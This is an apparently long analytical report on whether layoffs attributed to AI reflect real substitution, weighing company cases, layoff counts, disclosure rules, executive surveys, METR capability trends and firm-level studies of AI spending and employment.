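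Much of this customer service had previously been done by outsourced workers who were never part of Klarna's headcount, so the AI assistant can't explain much of the fall in Klarna's own staff. Financial pressure may explain more of it. Klarna's valuation had dropped from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion before the company became enthusiastic about AI, which gave it a reason to shrink anyway. Siemiatkowski seems to have overestimated how well AI could handle the harder conversations, though he was perhaps right about most of the others.

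IBM also slowed its hiring because it expected AI to replace jobs. In May 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that AI and automation could replace 30 percent of about 26,000 back-office jobs, or roughly 7,800, within five years, and that the company would slow or pause hiring for such roles. Two years later he told the Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources staff, and that IBM's total employment had risen because it had hired more programmers and salespeople. The forecast still had three years to run, but IBM had not laid off 7,800 people because of it, so the later hiring was not a reversal of such a layoff.

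### Did Ford replace its engineers with AI?

In June 2026 Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that the carmaker had mistakenly believed it could bring in AI and still get a high-quality product. Experienced engineers had left before anyone transferred their knowledge to the automated systems, which therefore worked from poor information. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) reports that, to fix this, Ford "rehired, newly hired, or promoted" 350 veterans, who trained junior staff and helped rebuild the data behind its AI tools.

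This confirms that Ford expected too much of AI, but not that it laid off 350 engineers because of it. The Tom's Guide headline, *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*, goes further than anything Poon said, since he was vague about why the earlier engineers had left. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that Ford did the hiring over three years and took on people from its suppliers as well as former employees. Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried posts since 2020, so some of the departures may well have come before generative AI.

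Ford's quality has improved, but there are several possible causes. It rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's 2026 survey of problems in the first 90 days of ownership. Besides hiring the veterans, Ford had set up a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 AI-powered tests. However, it had the most recalls of any US carmaker in the first half of 2026, although many probably concern older vehicles. Ford's experience is better evidence that AI needs experienced staff than that AI-related layoffs fail.

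### Surveys of regret and forecasts of rehiring

Surveys and forecasts suggest that reversals are common, but they are weaker evidence than these cases. Tom's Guide cites a February 2026 survey by Careerminds, which sells support services for dismissed staff. About a third of the companies that had made AI-led layoffs said they had since rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles. The answers depend on what each manager counts as an AI-led layoff and as the same role. A company that dismisses ten copywriters and later hires three editors to check AI-written text might say it has rehired for three of the roles, though AI has taken over much of the work.

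The research firm Gartner has predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire. AlphaSense reports that Forrester, another research firm, expects companies to reverse more than half of all layoffs attributed to AI. These forecasts are analysts' judgements, and both firms sell advice to the companies concerned, so they should be treated with the same caution as managers' predictions about AI.

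Gartner also surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Angelo (2026) reports that 80 percent of the companies had cut staff and that the cuts were not correlated with higher returns. This is a useful warning to managers who expect quick savings, but only about 70 companies had made no cuts, which is a small group for comparison. Companies with disappointing results may also have been more likely to cut staff, which would hide any benefit from the cuts.

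### Has AI caught up with the early cuts?

Most of these reversals concern decisions from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since, so a layoff that came too early in 2024 might be justified in late 2026. The best-known measurements of this progress come from METR, an evaluation organisation that times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the agent is predicted to complete in half of its attempts.

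The best models could complete tasks of about four minutes in early 2024 and about an hour by March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a tool that can manage only a tenth of the task length a firm needs would reach the full length in about a year. Cutting staff a year early may therefore seem sensible in hindsight, even if it looks impatient for the first few months.

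The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most employers. In February 2026, the horizon of the model Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours at 50 percent reliability but only about an hour at 80 percent. An employee can still use a tool that fails one time in five by catching its mistakes, but if the firm has dismissed that employee, someone else has to catch them.

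METR's tasks also mostly involve software, and models did worse when it tested their judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Task length may hardly matter for customer service. Most calls to a bank last only minutes, so the length of the conversation probably wasn't what limited Commonwealth Bank's voice bot.

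AI seems to be improving more slowly at real work than at METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. His ratios imply that, at 80 percent reliability, AI completed tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the same model, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure. If AI improved as fast at real work as at METR's tasks, it would stay five doublings, or 18 months, behind. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026, so the lag would be getting longer. However, staff may give AI vaguer and harder tasks as it improves, which would make progress look slower than it is.

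In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. That 37 percent was unchanged from a year earlier, although the share of organisations expanding AI across the business had risen from 38 to 44 percent. About 6 percent both attributed at least 5 percent of profit to AI and called its effect significant.

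AI may save labour even when profits stay flat, because a firm may pass the savings on to customers or spend them on AI fees. The survey also closed on June 8, before the strongest current models came out. But a company that dismisses people because it expects savings needs those savings to show up in its own profits.

Part of the delay is due to the firms rather than the models. Tinkoff and colleagues report that nearly three-quarters of the most successful group had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. In late 2026, a software company that has already redesigned how its engineers work has a better case for cutting staff before the savings arrive than it had in 2024. A better model removes only one of the obstacles for a company that has not redesigned its work.

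## What employers say about their cuts

Outsiders usually rely on a firm's own explanation for why it cut staff, and that explanation depends partly on the audience. US employers publicly attributed more than 142,000 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. New York's official layoff form has a box for automation, but no employer seems to have ticked it. In confidential surveys, most executives report that AI has not changed the size of their workforce.

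### Counting public announcements

Most news reports on AI layoffs rely on Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs. Its researchers use public statements and government filings to track the job cuts that US-based employers announce, according to CFO Dive. They sort the cuts by the reason the employer gives and have listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

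The 2025 figures in the table come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* (2026) and *October Challenger Report* (2025). The January 2026 figures come from the same firm's *Challenger Report*, and the May 2026 figures from CME Group. The later totals are from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) adds the AI counts.

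| Period | Announced job cuts | Cuts for which employers cited AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| October 2025 | 153,074 | 31,039 | 20% |
| January 2026 | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

In 2026, employers cited AI for 160 percent more cuts than in the first eleven months of 2025. AI's share of all cuts grew even faster, because the total fell by 41 percent. Government accounted for about half of the fall in cuts attributed to other causes, as the Department of Government Efficiency had driven nearly 300,000 cuts there the year before. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the same number of AI cuts would have made up 12 percent of it instead of 21 percent.

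The number of cuts that employers attribute to AI varies too much from month to month to measure how many jobs AI can do. October 2025 accounted for 57 percent of that year's total, and May and November 2026 together accounted for 42 percent of the total for 2026 so far. The figure for November 2026 was 17 times October's because a few large employers outside the technology industry announced cuts, not because AI had improved that much in a month. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate both named AI among their reasons. They probably account for most of November's AI total, since consumer products companies and insurers together announced 22,518 cuts that month.

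Procter & Gamble's plan also shows how a company can make an announced cut without layoffs. The company wants to shrink its product supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. If 7 percent of those employees leave each year and the company replaces none of them, the workforce will shrink by a quarter in four years without any dismissals. CME Group warns that Challenger's data do not separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones.

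Challenger's count also misses most layoffs, which are too small or too little publicized for its researchers to find. It recorded an average of 63,000 announced cuts a month in 2026, while US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Employers cited AI for an average of about 13,000 cuts a month, less than 1 percent of all US layoffs.

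The AI category also combines different causes. It can include both programmers dismissed because AI writes the code and programmers dismissed to pay for chips. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April 2026 that companies were "shifting budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs". According to Search Engine Journal, he saw AI actually replacing workers mainly in technology companies, where it can take over coding.

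Other trackers define the category even more broadly. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes layoffs that fund AI investment, replace people with AI or respond to "AI-driven market disruption". This last group could include an online homework service that loses its customers to chatbots, even if it has never used AI itself. Duarte's *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (2025) put the number of people affected in 2026 at more than 170,000 by early October, when Challenger's count was about 120,000.

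### The box on New York's layoff form

Larger US employers must give notice of a mass layoff under state and federal WARN (Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification) laws. Since March 2025, New York's form has included a checkbox for employers to mark if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick the box must name the technology.

HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported that more than 160 companies had filed layoff notices in New York by February 2026 and that none had cited AI. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all talked publicly about adopting AI. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) found the same in May and listed reasons employers did give, such as economic circumstances, lost contracts, bankruptcy and relocation. On December 3, *These states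 require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no notice that cited AI, but it gave no newer count of companies.

Some simple arithmetic shows how surprising this is. If a share p of employers would honestly tick the box, the chance that none of 160 does so is

(1 − p)^160

If p is 5 percent, the chance is about 1 in 3,700. The chance rises to 4 percent if p is 2 percent, and to 20 percent if p is 1 percent. So if employers fill in the form honestly, automation probably contributed to layoffs at fewer than about 2 percent of them. This doesn't necessarily contradict Challenger's 4.5 percent for 2025, because that figure counts jobs, and a few large employers accounted for most of them. The 160 companies also filed before most of the AI-related announcements of 2026.

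Still, some employers have probably left the box empty when they should have ticked it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said that without clearer guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". National Law Review points out that New York added the question without changing the law behind the form, so employers may doubt that they have to answer. They may also read "automation" narrowly or assume AI has to be the only cause.

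A company also has different incentives with each audience. When it tells investors that AI lets it run with fewer people, it is promising higher profits and can stay vague about which jobs AI does. On the form, it has to link a particular technology to the dismissal of particular people. That may help a union to challenge the layoffs, as happened at Commonwealth Bank, and the company gains nothing from ticking the box. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) reproduces a Bloomberg interview in which Sarah Rodehorst, head of a company that makes software for managing layoffs, spoke of "real reputational risk".

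A New York bill introduced in 2026 would require 90 days of continued pay or retraining for workers displaced by automation, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations. Companies that expect such a law may also want to avoid a record of having displaced workers through automation.

However, a company can truthfully credit AI in public and leave the form's automation box empty. If it cuts staff to pay for data centres, or because it expects AI to do their work next year, AI is the reason for the layoffs but automation has not contributed to them. The form covers only substitution, while the public counts also include layoffs explained by spending and reorganisation.

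Other states are writing their own rules. California's governor signed a law on September 30, 2026 that requires extra disclosure when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Giella reports that the law takes effect in July 2027 and that the state will publish quarterly summaries. Since October 2026, Connecticut employers have had to disclose whether the layoffs in their notices are connected to AI or other technological change. The difference in wording will affect what employers report, because they can more easily deny that AI "caused" a layoff than that it was "connected" to one.

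A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2026 would require listed companies, and businesses with more than 50 employees, to report each year how many people AI displaced, how many jobs it created and how many posts they left unfilled because of it. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The reports would improve on Challenger's count and the current form by separating layoffs from attrition, but they would still depend on what employers choose to attribute to AI.

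### What executives report in confidence

Executives answering a confidential survey don't have to impress investors or worry about regulators. Among these surveys, the Census Bureau's business survey has the broadest sample, about 1.2 million US businesses of all sizes. Around 5 percent of firms report that AI has changed their number of employees, and increases are about as common as decreases.

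Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and other economists surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for a February 2026 working paper. More than 80 percent said AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

The US executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey expected a faster change, with AI lowering their need for staff by about 1 percent within a year. But AI can lower a firm's need for staff without reducing its headcount, for instance if sales are growing or managers are slow to act.

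S&P Global found a shift towards job losses in its 2026 survey. Among large enterprises, the share reporting that AI had reduced jobs was 8 percentage points higher than the share reporting that it had added them. That gap could mean 10 percent against 2 or 40 percent against 32, and it does not measure how many jobs were lost or added.

Company size probably explains much of the difference between these surveys. The Census Bureau gives a business with six employees the same weight as a bank with 100,000, and the small business can't cut its staff by 3 percent. McKinsey's respondents are more like S&P Global's, since many work at large organisations, and their answers also leaned towards job losses, by 6 points.

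The surveys also differ in whether they cover past or expected cuts. Executives tend to expect more cuts than happen, by a factor of about two in McKinsey's surveys. None of these surveys separates layoffs from attrition.

Even so, the surveys suggest that public announcements may understate AI's total effect on jobs. The US has roughly 135 million private-sector jobs, so a 1 percent fall, as in the Atlanta Fed's survey, would mean about 1.35 million fewer jobs. Halving this to allow for overestimates leaves nearly 700,000, almost five times the number of cuts that employers publicly attributed to AI in 2026. Most of the difference would have to come from jobs that firms leave unfilled and layoffs too small to make the news.

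AI is also only one influence on headcount. S&P Global calculates that 994 companies (83 percent) in its S&P Global 1200 index had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, while 153 had more. It concludes that other factors were probably at least as important as AI in many cases. If so many large companies were shrinking anyway, an executive could easily have credited AI with a reduction that had several causes.

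### Is AI an excuse?

Those who suspect AI washing argue that AI gives companies a flattering explanation for bad news. In January 2026, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics said it suspected that some companies were presenting layoffs as progress when the real causes were weak demand or earlier over-hiring. Most of the hiring managers in the Resume.org survey admitted to this kind of framing. Oxford Economics also argued that productivity growth would have picked up if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, and it had not.

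Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also said in February 2026 that some companies were AI washing, though he thought AI was displacing some workers too. As a seller of AI, he benefits if customers believe it can replace labour, but he also has reason to avoid blame for layoffs.

The productivity argument only counts against large claims about AI. The 142,393 cuts in Challenger's 2026 count equal about 0.1 percent of private-sector jobs. If AI had taken over all of that work with no loss of output, productivity would have risen by about 0.1 percent, which is far too little to notice in national statistics. Oxford Economics would therefore have seen the same data even if every company that credited AI was telling the truth.

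There is also evidence that companies sometimes hide AI's role. In the first half of 2025, Challenger attributed 20,000 cuts to technology such as automation but only 75 explicitly to AI. Andy Challenger told CFO Dive that companies were using the phrase "technological update" more often, and he suspected some of these cuts were due to AI. In the second half of the year, employers cited AI for nearly 55,000 cuts. AI improved over those months, but not enough to explain a roughly 700-fold increase, so employers must have become much more willing to name it.

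Part of the increase in layoffs attributed to AI from 2025 to 2026 may reflect a change in how companies label layoffs rather than why they make them. The AI label could be more accurate than "technological update" if that term already meant AI, or less accurate if the real reason for the cuts was a bad year.

If AI were a good excuse for layoffs, more companies would probably use it. Employers gave other reasons for 79 percent of the cuts they announced in 2026. In November, "market and economic conditions" was the most common reason for the third month in a row, with 25,107 cuts, so many companies are evidently willing to admit that business is bad.

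Statements about AI replacing staff deserve somewhat more trust when they come from companies that don't sell AI. When Salesforce says that AI lets it employ fewer people, it is also advertising its own product. Procter & Gamble, which sells detergent and nappies, and Allstate, which sells insurance, have no AI tools to promote, although both still have shareholders who like to hear about lower costs.

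### Block

Block, the payments company that Jack Dorsey runs, is a good test because Dorsey gave an unusually clear reason for its cuts. On February 26, 2026, he announced that Block would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. He wrote that the business was strong and that AI tools had changed what it means to run a company.

Critics pointed to Block's earlier growth. Its annual reports show 3,835 employees at the end of 2019 and almost 13,000 at the end of 2023. After the layoffs, Block would still employ about 55 percent more people than in 2019. Asked about this online, Dorsey conceded that Block had over-hired during the pandemic because he had built separate organisations for its two main products, Square and Cash App. He added that the company had corrected this in mid-2024.

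Headcount alone doesn't show that Block was overstaffed, though, because a company that grows as much as Block did needs more staff. Its gross profit rose from about $1.9 billion in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2025, and gross profit per employee roughly doubled to $1 million.

When Block cut 931 jobs in March 2025, Dorsey told employees that the company was not trying to replace people with AI, although AI was already a fashionable excuse for layoffs. He later said that AI models had become much more capable in December 2025, close to the date Matthew Prince gave for the change at Cloudflare. Their agreement makes both accounts a little more convincing, though each could have heard the same talk in the industry.

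The size of the cut is harder to explain by substitution. If the models became good enough in December, AI would have had to take over about 40 percent of the company's work in less than three months, including work in departments that had barely started using it. More likely, Block already had some staff it could manage without, and Dorsey expected AI to take over the work of the others it cut later. He said as much when he explained that he preferred one large cut to repeated small ones. AI therefore probably had more effect on the timing and size of the layoffs than on whether there were any.

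### Amazon

Amazon executives gave conflicting reasons for the same layoffs. In June 2025 the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees he expected generative AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. In October Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts. Beth Galetti, its head of personnel, called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and wrote that Amazon needed to be leaner to make use of it.

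Two days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He said the reason was culture, by which he meant that years of fast growth had left the company with too many layers of management. When Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs in January 2026, Galetti also emphasised management layers and bureaucracy.

Andy Challenger agreed with Jassy's second account. In his firm's January report, he said Amazon's cut "appears to be due more to over hiring and reducing layers" than to AI. His researchers cannot have counted it as an AI cut either, because they attributed only 7,624 cuts to AI in January, fewer than half of Amazon's 16,000, but 20,044 to restructuring. How they classify one company's cuts can therefore change the national AI count a great deal. If they had filed Amazon's under AI, AI's share of all cuts that month would have been 22 percent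 instead of 7.

Amazon's empty checkbox in New York is consistent with Jassy's explanation, so it isn't evidence that the company hid anything. His two statements don't really contradict each other, since he predicted that AI would reduce staff in the future and denied that it had caused the October cuts. Galetti's message falls between the two statements, because a company that removes layers to move faster with AI is reorganising around it, even if AI does none of the dismissed managers' work.

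Amazon may also have cut jobs to pay for AI but, as at Meta, the savings would cover only a small share of the spending. Assuming each job costs $200,000 a year, cutting 30,000 would save $6 billion a year, or 3 percent of the roughly $200 billion that Amazon planned to invest in 2026.

Jassy's denial is also a problem for the simplest version of the AI washing argument, which says that companies credit AI for layoffs because investors reward them for it. He was speaking to investors, and Amazon sells AI services, yet he blamed the company's own structure. Perhaps he worried more about frightened employees and politicians than about the share price.

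### Do investors reward companies for crediting AI?

Andy Challenger said in February 2026 that "the market appears to be rewarding companies that mention [AI]". For example, Block's shares rose by more than 20 percent in after-hours trading when it announced the layoffs.

Investors may simply have been pricing in the savings. Block was worth about $33 billion at the time, so a 20 percent rise added $6.6 billion. If each of the 4,000 employees cost $250,000 a year, the layoffs would save $1 billion a year, or perhaps $750 million after tax. At ten times annual earnings, those savings are worth $7.5 billion. Investors could have valued the cuts this highly even if Dorsey had never mentioned AI, provided they believed Block could do without these employees, though an explanation based on AI may have helped convince them. Block also raised its profit forecast the same evening, which would normally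 lift the shares too.

Researchers try to isolate the effect of an announcement by calculating an abnormal return, which is the change in a company's share price minus the change expected from the whole market's movement that day. This method can't separate the effects of two pieces of news published together. Companies often announce layoffs with their quarterly results, so a single case shows little about how investors react to the stated reason for the layoffs.

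Cloudflare's shares, by contrast, fell sharply after it announced its AI reorganisation, though its revenue forecast may have caused the drop. In late 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts found that, across a larger group of companies, shares had fallen by an average of about 2 percent after recent layoff announcements. The fall was bigger when companies said they were restructuring. Investors seem to have suspected that these companies were in worse shape than they admitted.

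The evidence therefore does not show that crediting AI reliably raises a company's share price. But executives decide what to say before they know how investors will react. If they have noticed Block's 20 percent gain but not Goldman's average, they have a motive to credit AI even if doing so does not raise their own share price.

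## Whether firms that spend more on AI grow or shrink

Employers explain layoffs differently to different audiences, so evidence that does not rely on their explanations is useful. A firm that pays an AI company every month is probably using AI, and researchers can check whether it then employs more or fewer people.

In June 2026 Kharazian and colleagues matched data on AI spending and headcount for 21,559 US firms. The spending data are payments to AI vendors in Ramp's card and bill records, and the headcounts are Revelio Labs' monthly estimates, based on online professional profiles. The data run from January 2021 to February 2026.

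A firm counts as an AI adopter in the study if it spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Of these firms, 5,633 met that test and 15,926 never did. The heavy adopters are the 1,664 firms in the top third by early AI spending per employee, and the other 3,969 are light adopters.

### Comparing early adopters with later ones

The selection problem was large here. In the year before adoption, headcount had grown by 8.9 percent at the typical heavy adopter and by 5.4 percent at the typical light adopter. The typical firm that never adopted had grown by 1.6 percent. Venture capital funds had invested in 34 percent of adopters, but in fewer than 10 percent of the other firms.

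Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that adopted later. Suppose one software company starts paying for AI in March 2024 and a similar one in March 2025. For the twelve months in between, the second company gives an idea of how the first would have developed without AI. Once it adopts too, it leaves the comparison group. The estimate is a difference-in-differences:

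effect = change in headcount at adopters − change over the same months at firms that have yet to adopt

The table shows the main results, averaged over the first 24 months after adoption. Asterisks mark changes that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| | Light adopters | Heavy adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Average headcount before adoption | 193 | 27 |
| AI spending per employee per month | $2.78 | $33.67 |
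| Total headcount | −0.6% | +10.2%* |
| Entry-level headcount | −1.7% | +12.0%* |
| Engineering headcount | −0.4% | +7.3%* |
| Customer service headcount | −2.0% | +6.3%* |
| Entry-level share of staff | −0.5 points* | +1.1 points* |

Headcount grew at heavy adopters, whereas a simple substitution account predicts that it would shrink. Even customer service grew, although it is the department where AI has the best record of taking over work. The growth was clear only in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies. Headcount at heavy adopters there rose by 13.4 percent. In every other sector, the change was too small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

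The 10.2 percent is an average over all the months of data after firms adopted AI, not growth over two years. Early months count for more because many firms had adopted only recently. The gap between heavy adopters and the comparison firms was about 7 percent after six months, 21 percent after a year and 57 percent after two years, though few firms contribute to the last figure.

Light adopters matter more for the question of layoffs because they employ far more people. Multiplying the number of firms by their average headcount gives about 768,000 employees at light adopters and 44,000 at heavy ones. If the average changes applied to firms of every size, heavy adopters would have gained about 4,500 jobs and light adopters would have lost about 4,600. The loss is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so light adopters may not have shrunk. The gain at heavy adopters is about 10 percent,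 but it adds little to total employment because those firms are very small.

The estimate for light adopters is also too imprecise to rule out a modest decline, since its margin of error runs from a fall of nearly 4 percent to a rise of nearly 3 percent. The study would probably not have detected a 1 percent reduction in staff from AI, which is what US executives expected in the Atlanta Fed's survey.

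### Would these firms have grown anyway?

Kharazian has answered this objection several times. In HCAMag's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*, he argues that growth sped up after adoption, even compared with firms that had been growing at similar rates. This is the main strength of comparing early adopters with later ones. When heavy and light adopters are combined, headcounts at early and later adopters did move closely together before adoption.

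The comparison firms are a worse match for heavy adopters alone. In 3 of the 11 pre-adoption months that Kharazian and colleagues checked, headcount at heavy adopters already differed from headcount at the comparison firms by more than chance would normally explain. The gain in the information sector is more convincing because none of the 11 months showed such a difference there.

But a good match before adoption can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. Suppose a start-up closes a funding round in March, buys coding agents in April and hires over the following year. Its headcount will grow faster than that of a similar start-up still looking for investors, and AI will seem to be the cause. Raymond and Dillon faced the same problem in studying buyers of GitHub's coding assistant.

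Funding, or something like it, is probably part of the explanation, because the effect seems too large for these firms' AI use alone to have caused it. A heavy adopter with 27 employees initially spent about $11,000 a year on AI. A 57 percent gap after two years would mean about 15 extra employees, who would cost $1.9 million a year at the group's average salary. Firms with two years of data had also adopted AI by February 2024, when the best AI agents could complete software tasks of only about four minutes.

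Kharazian and colleagues attribute the widening gap to a learning curve, in which firms need six to twelve months to find good uses for AI and then expand. New funding that a firm spends gradually would also produce this pattern. They acknowledge that the mechanism "remains unresolved".

Kharazian also suggests why large technology companies are shrinking while Ramp's heavy adopters grow. In *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (Herrera, 2026), he says that the large companies hired too many people during the pandemic and that some now blame AI for the correction. Companies that did not overhire, he says, have continued to grow. This is plausible, but it attributes the difference to past hiring, so it gives no reason to think that AI caused the growth.

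### What $34 a month can show

The heavy adopters initially spent about $400 per employee a year. For a firm of 27 people, that is around $900 a month, enough to buy everyone a chatbot subscription or to let a few engineers use coding agents regularly. This is much lighter use than at Cloudflare, where staff ran thousands of agent sessions a day.

Kharazian argues that the measure identifies the right firms even if the amounts are small. In Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, he explains that firms in the top third tend to buy several models and more advanced products, such as coding agents. Spending also rose after the first three months, though not to thousands of dollars per employee. The paper also reports that early spending was closely correlated with spending two years later.

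The ranking probably separates serious users from firms with a few chatbot accounts. But a result for firms that spend $400 per employee a year can't be extended to firms that spend $10,000 or $100,000. At $400, the bill is too small to test the spending explanation. Substitution is also more likely when agents handle whole tasks, which requires higher spending.

### Dismissals that headcount hides

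Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* is typical of the study's press coverage, but the study measured neither hiring nor layoffs. A firm can lay people off and still grow if it hires enough others, so layoffs could have occurred despite the 10.2 percent gain.

Revelio's profiles record when people join and leave a firm, so the data could show hires and departures separately, though not whether a departure was voluntary. Kharazian and colleagues report only the number of people in each group. No job category shrank at heavy adopters, so on average these firms were not cutting one department to expand another, but they could still have replaced some engineers with other engineers.

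At light adopters, the mix of staff shifted slightly, as substitution would predict. The entry-level share of staff fell by half a percentage point, and the customer service share fell by about a quarter of a point. In a firm of 193 people, half a point is about one person. The entry-level decline may only reflect slower hiring of juniors, but it contradicts the positive reports about entry-level work, all of which came from heavy adopters.

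Firms that shrank drastically may also have disappeared from the data. Kharazian and colleagues used only months in which a firm had at least five employees and spent at least $5,000 through Ramp. A start-up that cut its staff from twelve to four would therefore drop out rather than count as a large decline. The same cutoffs applied to the comparison firms, so they could have raised or lowered the estimate.

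Ramp has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells payment and finance software to the kind of firm that grew. Kharazian, its lead economist, advised business owners who had tried AI without seeing gains to "keep at it". The data do not support that advice very well, because they show that heavy spenders grew more than light ones, but not that a light spender would grow if it spent more. However, the paper reports no gains at light adopters or in most sectors, and it includes a warning against relying on its larger estimates, which come from comparisons with firms that never adopted AI. Ramp could have left these out if it only wanted good publicity.

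### Job adverts at a million firms

SIEPR points out that Ramp's customers are not typical US businesses. Federal Reserve economists Liu and Webber (2026) used a broader sample in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, drawn from a database that covers nearly all online job adverts in the United States. They tested whether firms and industries that adopted AI went on to advertise fewer jobs between September 2023 and November 2025.

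The adoption rates for industries come from the Census Bureau's business survey. Across 72 industries, higher adoption was not followed by fewer job adverts one, three, six or twelve months later. Most of the estimates were slightly positive, but only one of the eight was statistically significant. They are also imprecise, since at the average adoption rate of 10 percent, the six-month estimate is compatible with anything from 4 percent fewer adverts to 3 percent more.

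The comparison of individual firms is far more precise, since it includes 1.05 million of them. Here Liu and Webber measured adoption by the share of a firm's earlier adverts that asked for experience with AI or machine learning. After one month, the coefficient was 0.082. The average share of such adverts was only 1.6 percent, so the implied effect is tiny:

0.082 × 1.6% ≈ 0.13% more adverts

The effect was about 0.04 percent after six months and zero after a year. Liu and Webber call these "precisely-estimated null effects" and warn that even the small positive ones are probably not causal.

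Because the measure of adoption is based on job adverts, it identifies firms that recruit AI specialists better than firms that use AI heavily internally. A firm that gives all its staff a chatbot but never mentions AI in an advert counts as not having adopted it. A firm that advertises for machine-learning engineers is already hiring, so it will probably advertise other jobs the following month as well, which may be why the coefficient starts out positive and then fades.

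The fading also contrasts with the Ramp data, where the gap kept widening for two years. If AI adoption normally led to strong growth, we would expect some sign of it in job adverts a year later. The fading therefore makes it more likely that the growth of Ramp's heavy adopters is specific to young technology companies.

Job adverts don't show layoffs, and Liu and Webber counted only the total number of adverts. As they point out, a firm may have switched from advertising for one occupation to advertising for another. Their results do count against the idea that AI adoption caused the general decline in US job adverts after the pandemic recovery.

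### Following the staff of Danish workplaces

Denmark has better data for finding hidden dismissals because its official registers record every employee's job and working hours each month. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked these registers to a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software development, customer support and accounting.

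Humlum and Vestergaard treated a workplace as an adopter if the employer encouraged staff to use chatbots, as about 43 percent of employers did. They compared how adopters and other workplaces changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By December 2024 they found no difference in total hours worked, and their estimates rule out an effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. The result was the same at workplaces that had also bought their own chatbot and trained staff to use it, where 28 percent of workers used chatbots every day.

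They also followed the people who had worked at each place before ChatGPT came out, including those who later left, and found no change in their hours either. This is direct evidence against the possibility, left open by the Ramp study, that a firm's headcount holds up only because new people replace the old ones. If many of the original staff had lost their jobs and struggled to find new ones, their hours would have fallen.

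The evidence on turnover is too imprecise to rule out large layoffs. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out changes in monthly job churn, the rate at which workplaces create and cut jobs, of more than 0.5 percent of employment. But an extra 0.5 percent every month would add up to 6 percent in a year, a large layoff by most standards. The figures for hours would also stay almost unchanged if a dismissed worker quickly found a similar job. Estimates for single occupations, such as customer support, are even more uncertain.

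In the survey, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17 percent of users at workplaces with active chatbot programmes had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 percent where the employer had done nothing. So these employers reorganised work around AI by changing what their staff did instead of replacing them.

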